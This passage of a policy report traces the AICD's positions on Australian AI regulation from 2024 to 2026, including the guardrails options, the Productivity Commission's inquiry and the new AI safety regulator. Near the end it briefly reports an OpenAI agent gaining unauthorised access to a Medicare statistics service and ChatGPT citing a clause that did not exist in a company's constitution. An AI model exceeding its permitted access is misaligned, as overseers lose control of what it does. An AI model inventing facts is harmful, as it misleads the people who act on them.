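The AICD repeated its May suggestion that organisations should be able to ask a regulator to confirm a planned use. It now added that vetting might need to be mandatory for some uses, such as those that pose a serious risk to national security or critical infrastructure. It cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of certain powerful models to notify the government and share their safety tests. The AICD's idea was stricter than the order, which did not make developers wait for approval. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

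The Human Technology Institute also wanted an independent authority to review whether a system was high-risk. This review would be voluntary in most cases and perhaps compulsory for uses such as weapons. The institute mentioned a British service that answers innovators' questions about how the rules apply to them, but whose advice does not bind regulators or certify that a product complies. A similar service in Australia would be cheaper to run than formal approval, but would give directors less of the reassurance the AICD was seeking.

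Regulators' capacity is a serious difficulty. ASIC had recently examined 23 financial firms and found more than 600 AI models in use or development. It questioned whether regulators should carry out the formal compliance checks under guardrail 10 for so many models. The same doubt applies to voluntary vetting, especially if cautious boards submit every system they are unsure about.

### What a board would have to do

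The AICD asked who within an organisation would have to make the risk assessment, and how far the board would be involved. It asked whether anyone would have to sign the assessment, and how often the organisation would have to repeat it. It also asked whether the organisation would have to disclose its full analysis or only the result, who would receive it, and whether the public could see it.

These details could affect directors more than the guardrails themselves. The Department had made the organisation accountable, but a law can do that and still require a director's signature. In 2011 the Federal Court found that directors of Centro, a shopping centre group, had breached section 180 when they approved accounts that misclassified large short-term debts. If directors had to sign an AI risk assessment, a court might similarly expect them to have read and understood it.

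The AICD didn't say what answers it wanted. It might have argued that managers should assess each system and the board should oversee the process, which would fit how it usually describes a board's work. The Department had partly answered the disclosure question by saying that organisations would publish their accountability processes and keep records, including on risk management, for the authorities. A rejected job applicant would benefit from seeing the assessment itself, but the AICD took no position on whether applicants should see it.

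The Human Technology Institute considered whether breaching the guardrails should be a crime for which company officers could be liable. It thought this too harsh, except perhaps where someone seriously defied a regulator or court. It also suggested reducing the liability of organisations that had complied in good faith. The AICD did not ask for this protection, although its members would probably have welcomed it.

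### The voluntary standard as a trial

The AICD had promoted the Voluntary AI Safety Standard to directors, but did not present it as a substitute for law. It thought the government should watch how organisations used the standard and build the lessons into the mandatory guardrails. It also wanted the guardrails to include and expand the standard's examples of high-risk and low-risk uses. The Human Technology Institute likewise thought the standard's advice and examples could form the basis of guidance.

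Reusing the examples would be easy and helpful, but learning from the standard's use would be harder because it was only one month old. The AICD did not say how long the government should watch before legislating. Organisations that adopt a voluntary standard are also likely to be more careful than those that ignore it, so their experience could show what compliance costs but not how to deal with companies that resist. The institute cited a 2024 survey in which only 23% of organisations had specific oversight and control measures for AI.

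The standard could not have tested guardrail 10, because it does not require conformity assessments. For evidence on that guardrail, the institute looked to New York City, which passed a law in 2021 requiring bias audits of AI hiring tools. According to the reports it cited, companies sidestepped the requirements and failed to publish audits with poor results. The institute concluded that self-assessment was not enough, and wanted outside auditors to assess most high-risk systems and regulators to assess the riskiest.

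### The case for Option 2

The AICD called Option 2, framework legislation, the "most practical and balanced" choice. It shared the Department's worry that Option 1, amending laws one sector at a time, would be slow and uneven, and added that the burden on business would accumulate. It opposed Option 3, a standalone AI Act, "at this early stage". It said that only the EU had imposed prescriptive requirements and that critics already thought them vague and bad for innovation. Like the Department, it cited the cost of setting up a new regulator. The AICD preferred to learn from the countries that develop most AI, and pointed to Singapore's AI Verify, a set of standardised tests that companies can use to check their systems against ethical principles.

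As in May, the AICD wanted AI rules to fit with reforms to privacy, data and cyber security law. The government had just introduced a bill that would require organisations to be more open about automated decisions, and this requirement overlapped with guardrails 5, 6 and 7. The AICD cited a law firm's count of about 100 laws, standards and enforceable guidelines on keeping and managing data in financial services alone.

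ASIC supported much of this. It thought Options 1 and 2 would both use existing regulators' knowledge of their industries, and that Option 2 would be more consistent. A new regulator could confuse businesses about which rules applied and consumers about where to complain. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia also preferred guardrails to a comprehensive AI Act "at this early stage". The Human Technology Institute thought either Option 2 or Option 3 could work if Parliament drafted it well.

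Consumer groups disagreed. ACCAN, the peak body for communications consumers, supported Option 3 in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) because it would set a baseline for both government and business, with a well-resourced regulator to enforce it. CHOICE wanted a standalone law and an AI Commissioner. These are only a few of the replies. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024) report in *Taking responsibility* that the government had published 275 by 17 October.

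The AICD's choice of Option 2 fits poorly with its main complaint, that deployers depend on developers. Many of the existing laws that Option 2 relies on do not cover developers. ASIC thought Option 3 would probably fix this. Under Option 2, the accounting firm might have to manage the risks of a model whose developer had no duty to tell it anything. The AICD also objected that Option 1 would be slow, but Option 2 depends on amending other laws too, so the same objection applies to it, though less strongly.

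### Silence on general-purpose AI

The AICD listed seven of the Department's 16 questions as relevant to its letter. It did not list the questions about harms to First Nations people and the use of their knowledge, which uses to ban, further limitations of the options, or which option would adapt best to sudden advances in technology. The letter touched on adaptability by asking for a mechanism to review the rules.

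The AICD also did not answer any of the four questions on general-purpose AI. In May it had doubted that such systems needed their own regulation. In October it neither repeated nor withdrew that view, and mentioned general-purpose models only when it asked how copyright law affected their training data. Elsewhere it said that frontier systems could heighten cyber security risks, and that the government should consider specific obligations for AI that seriously threatened cyber security, national security or critical infrastructure.

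This was a large omission, because the Department proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model. The accounting firm's drafting tool almost certainly runs on one. If that automatically made the tool high-risk, the firm's assessment against the six principles would be irrelevant, as would most of the AICD's proposed exclusions. ASIC supported the Department's proposal on much the same grounds. The Human Technology Institute said it had not reached a view and referred the government to specialists such as the Gradient Institute.

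## 2025 and 2026: AI-specific law as a last resort, and the government's decision

In 2025 the AICD again called for a review of existing law before any new AI law, a step it had wanted in 2023 but left out in October 2024. It did so in three submissions about the economy, none of them mainly about AI. Two went to the Productivity Commission, which the Treasurer had asked to find ways of raising productivity. The third went to the Treasury before the Economic Reform Roundtable.

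### June and July 2025

In Question 24 of its consultation, the Commission asked what challenges organisations face in using AI. The AICD answered in *Productivity Commission inquiry on the five pillars of productivity* (2025), dated 6 June, that directors lacked clear guidance on how existing laws apply to AI and did not know what new law to expect. The government had proposed mandatory guardrails nine months earlier, but had published neither a draft bill nor an account of the gaps the bill would fill.

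At this point the AICD still thought the guardrails might go ahead. It asked that any bill fill real gaps, fit with privacy and cyber security reform, and work alongside other countries' rules. It also suggested that guardrails could form part of a wider framework for privacy and data. Its answer relied mainly on what members had told it during the 2024 consultations, so it is not new evidence that directors had changed their minds.

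By 25 July the AICD's emphasis had moved to growth. Its *Economic Reform Roundtable* (2025) asked the government to cut regulatory costs by 25% by 2030 and to adopt "a mindset of regulating for growth rather than regulating for risk". It said new AI rules should apply only to gaps that guidance or targeted amendments could not easily fill. The passage on AI deals mostly with choosing the kinds of AI that Australia could build well, and with the planning approvals and power supply that data centres need. It does not mention the guardrails.

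In its July 2025 letter, the AICD also asked the government to commit to no new director liability laws for corporate misconduct, and to urgently review the many rules that require directors to sign off on something. The prudential regulator had counted about 150 requirements on boards in its own standards. In October 2024 the AICD had asked whether anyone would have to sign an AI risk assessment, without saying what answer it wanted. The July letter leaves little doubt that it did not want directors to have to sign.

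### The automated-decision rule

The harshest passage in the June letter concerned a Privacy Act amendment that Parliament had passed in November 2024 to make organisations disclose automated decisions. According to Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, from 10 December 2026 an organisation covered by the Act must disclose in its privacy policy if it uses software to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The privacy regulator reads this broadly, and the rule applies even when a person reviews the decision, so the retail chain would have to disclose its hiring tool even if a manager approved every rejection.

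The AICD called the rule "a regressive new compliance obligation" that would not give individuals meaningful transparency. It objected that the rule covers common software such as Microsoft Excel as well as AI, and it saw no consumer harm that justified such a wide scope.

This is an odd complaint from a body that wants technology-neutral law. The rule covers spreadsheets because it regulates the decision, whatever software is used, which is what technology-neutral means. Simple software can also do great damage. Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used a simple algorithm to issue debt notices to welfare recipients. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, written for the Human Technology Institute, note that the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion but led to $2.4 billion in payouts.

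The AICD has a better case on the benefits. It described privacy notices as long, legalistic and impenetrable to most people, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to look for a line in a privacy policy. But that is a reason to tell applicants directly, as guardrail 6 would have required. The AICD instead wanted the government to pause the remaining privacy reforms, although in 2023 it had cited the same Privacy Act review as its main example of worthwhile amendments.

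### The September position

In August 2025 the Commission published draft recommendations. It wanted government agencies to finish their gap analyses, in which they assess what extra risk AI adds in a particular use, whether existing rules cover that risk, and how to change the rules if they don't. It also wanted the government to pause the guardrails until these analyses were complete, and to use AI-specific regulation only as a last resort.

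The AICD replied on 15 September, in a second AICD's *Productivity Commission inquiry on the five pillars of productivity* (2025) with almost the same title as the first. It supported all three recommendations. Its position on the guardrails was as follows:

- The government should apply them only where existing law cannot mitigate a harm and new technology-neutral law is not possible.
- It should take no steps to implement them until it has completed the gap analyses.
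- Where it already knows of high-risk areas that it can deal with by non-statutory means, it should do so urgently, in parallel with the analyses.
- It should consider whether framework legislation, as in Option 2, could fill any gaps in a technology-neutral way.

The AICD presented this as a continuation of its October 2024 position, when it had opposed an AI-specific Act and recommended framework legislation. That is accurate but leaves out that it had also broadly agreed with the ten guardrails, without asking for a review first. By September 2025, the purpose of framework legislation had changed from enacting the guardrails to filling gaps, possibly without the guardrails.

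This technology-neutral framework is hard to picture, because Option 2 was a law that defined high-risk AI. A neutral version would have to cover high-risk decisions made by any software, so it would probably also cover the spreadsheets that the AICD had complained about in June.

The first condition is also so strict, if read literally, that the guardrails might never apply, because Parliament can nearly always write a technology-neutral rule, even if that rule works badly. For example, it could address biased hiring tools by requiring employers to test any automated method of selection.

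The AICD wanted the reviews done quickly and said they should not delay guidance. It pointed to possible gaps that others had found, such as facial recognition and AI that imitates a person. But it set no deadline and expected the analysis to need updating as the technology changed, so it is unclear when the government could call the work complete.

The AICD had also become less favourable towards Europe's approach. In October 2024 it had borrowed exceptions from the EU's AI Act, but it now quoted the Draghi report's warning that uncertain rules could shut European companies out of early AI innovations. It wanted Australia to make innovation an explicit aim of AI regulation, and to let companies test products under a regulator's supervision in "regulatory sandboxes".

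### What the evidence on directors' burden can show

The AICD sent the Commission advice from the law firm Allens with its September letter. It had first commissioned the advice in 2019, and Allens had updated it for 2025. Allens compared directors' liability in Australia with that in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Hong Kong. According to the AICD, Australian directors face more legal risks and heavier penalties, and Australia keeps adding specific liability provisions on top of directors' general duties.

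Comparing what the law provides in each country does not, on its own, show whether the extra liability makes companies behave better or how much it discourages sensible risks. The comparison also has little bearing on the guardrails, because the Department had not proposed personal liability for directors. If Allens is right, its findings are a good reason to keep director sign-offs out of an AI law, but only weakly support having no AI law at all.

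The AICD's other evidence was its survey of directors for the first half of 2025. It reported that 59% said compliance and regulation was the main factor affecting their board's risk appetite. In July it added that this was almost 20 percentage points ahead of cost-of-living pressures, so about 40% named those. The two figures add up to almost 100%, so directors could probably choose more than one factor. If so, "main" is too strong, as "number 1 issue" was when the AICD described its 2024 survey to the Senate.

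Laws are also supposed to affect how much risk a board will take. The 59% could include boards that reject an untested hiring tool because of anti-discrimination law, as well as boards that give up a harmless tool because nobody can tell them what the law requires. The survey does not distinguish between them. In the same survey, 70% of directors thought a major deregulation agenda would help productivity and growth, but directors are among those whose obligations deregulation would reduce.

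Neither the advice nor the survey measures the cost of AI rules. The AICD was planning economic research on what regulation costs business, but the examples it gave were existing requirements such as corporate reporting.

### Two institutes that thought a review was not enough

Davis and colleagues at the Human Technology Institute, the AICD's partner on guidance for directors, wrote to the Commission on the same day in September. They agreed that technology-neutral law should be the default, but they wanted framework legislation for high-risk AI straight away, alongside a quick gap analysis of only the greatest risks. They called a review of all Australian law a "Herculean task" and thought it unnecessary because the priorities were already largely clear.

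Their main argument was that waiting would do harm. Companies put off investing in AI when they do not know what the rules will be, so a pause would prolong the uncertainty business was complaining about. A government that waits may also end up legislating in a hurry after a crisis, as they thought Australia had done with social media and cyber security.

The first half of this argument is weaker than it looks, because a firm promise not to legislate would also end the uncertainty, provided companies believed it. Businesses that spoke to the Commission wanted a decision but did not all want the same one. The technology industry group AIIA preferred existing frameworks, while the accounting software company MYOB asked for clarity on the guardrails and on who in the supply chain would carry the legal risk. The events of 2026 gave more support to the second half.

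Davis and colleagues also objected that the Commission had estimated AI's benefits, at $116 billion over ten years, but not its harms. They roughly estimated that AI could add about $500 million a year to scam losses, by attributing to it a rise of more than 25% in early 2025. Their stronger evidence came from the national auditor, which found that the Australian Taxation Office had not completed a data ethics assessment for 74% of the 43 AI models it was using. The Tax Office is large and well resourced, so small companies are unlikely to do much better unless they are required to.

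The Gradient Institute's *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025) raised a different objection, that the Commission's recommendations would suit a new form of transport just as well as AI. The institute thought this was acceptable for older systems such as credit-scoring models, but not for the most advanced general-purpose ones. It repeated its earlier warning that the abilities of such models are hard to predict, and added that even their developers understand little about how they work. It argued that reviewing each use separately could miss dangers that come from the model itself, and that a review might be out of date by the time an agency finished it.

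In 2023 the institute had wanted developers to show that frontier models were safe before releasing them. It now thought that broad mandatory rules were not necessarily the most urgent step, and asked for a national body to research and monitor advanced AI. This body would be similar to the AI Safety Institute that the AICD requested in each of its 2025 submissions. Unlike the institute, the AICD assumed that existing regulators could cope once they had better information. The AICD also did not distinguish between advanced AI and other kinds.

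### December 2025: no standalone AI law

The government then moved most of the way towards the AICD's position. In October 2025 it issued the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the voluntary standard's ten guardrails into six practices. On 2 December it released the National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws rather than a standalone AI Act. It also established an AI Safety Institute.

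The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), followed on 10 December and welcomed the plan. It dropped the separate recommendation to pause the guardrails, but cited them and the EU's AI Act as examples of economy-wide regulation that should be a last resort. It also loosened the test for AI-specific law, which could now be justified where a technology-neutral law was feasible but could not adequately reduce the harm. The Commission compared this to imported cars, which have to meet design rules because general law would not do enough about defective ones. The change removes a problem with the AICD's wording, under which a poor neutral law would still rule out a better specific one.

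The Commission recommended using a gap analysis by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, as a template for others. The agency had found its legislation largely appropriate for AI, though many of its findings called for more review and consultation. Its analysis covered a single Act, whereas the Commission wanted urgent reviews across most of civil and criminal law, which could easily take years.

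The Productivity Commission also looked at AI legislation in the 38 OECD countries. Jurisdictions with no AI-specific law produced 49% of the group's economic output, and those with broad AI laws produced 35%. The AICD had advised alignment with major trading partners since 2023, but those partners differed in their approaches to AI law.

The AICD's influence on these events is hard to judge. The Commission reached its draft position between the June and September submissions, and other business groups were asking for similar things.

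### Directors under existing law

Without an AI Act, a director's responsibilities for AI still come from sections 180 and 181 and from the laws that bind the company, as the AICD and ASIC had both pointed out. The AICD helps directors meet those responsibilities with its *Director's Guide to AI Governance* and webinars.

Courts have begun to comment on directors' own use of AI. *AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes two judgments from 2026. In a case that ASIC brought over the casino company Star Entertainment, the Federal Court recognised that many directors read their board papers with the help of AI, and saw nothing wrong with that. It objected to directors relying on AI summaries privately, without any agreed policy, and said technology could not displace their judgement. In the other case, two directors asked ChatGPT how to remove a third shareholder. ChatGPT cited a clause that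 did not exist in the company's constitution, and the judge found that the directors had acted oppressively.

Neely accepts that this is weak evidence, since neither court held a board liable for using a summary tool. The cases are also little help in deciding how closely a board should supervise a tool that the company uses on other people, such as the retailer's hiring software. A cautious board would at least want a policy on both kinds of tool.

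Neely sees another risk in regulating AI through many separate laws. Each obligation looks narrow, so none seems urgent, and a single line about AI in the company's risk register understates the exposure. The AICD had hoped that relying on existing law would make things simpler for boards. This spares them a new regime, but they still have to work out which existing laws apply.

### 2026: the government returns to legislation

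The government's December decision stood for about seven months. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an Office of AI and plans for national standards set in law, Dundas Lawyers reported. The office sits in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and is meant to coordinate AI regulation, investment and safety, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. In both July and September 2025, the AICD had asked for that department to coordinate digital policy.

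Other parts of the package suited the AICD less. Maddocks' *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026) lists a single framework for large data centres, possible stronger copyright protection and consumer safety measures. Five days later the government added a "digital duty of care" and a second round of privacy reforms to its priorities, although the AICD had wanted the privacy reforms paused. A consultation paper in September proposed safety conditions for training frontier AI, including incident reporting.

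Also in September, the public learned that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service in June. On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" (Business Standard, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, 2026). According to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, frontier developers would have to assess risks, secure their systems during development and use, report incidents to the government and let third parties evaluate their models.

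A review of the incident also recommended a criminal offence for companies that create a model and fail to take reasonable steps to stop it doing harm. Business Standard reported that the government would accept every recommendation. A day later, Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* described the offence as still under consideration.

Searches in early December 2026 found no AICD response to the July or November announcements. In earlier submissions, it had opposed a standalone AI Act and a new regulator, and asked for gap analyses first. But in October 2024 it also said the government should consider specific obligations for AI that seriously threatened cyber security or critical infrastructure. An agent breaking into a government health service comes close to that description. The proposed offence would apply to companies, so it would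 not directly conflict with the AICD's rule against new director liability. Directors of a convicted developer could still face questions under section 180 about whether they had taken reasonable care.

Most AICD members sit on the boards of organisations that use AI but do not train frontier models, so the November measures would rarely bind those organisations. They might benefit from independent evaluations if developers had to publish the results. But the planned duties mainly concern security and serious harm, so a retailer that wants to know whether its hiring tool is biased would probably still have to ask its supplier.
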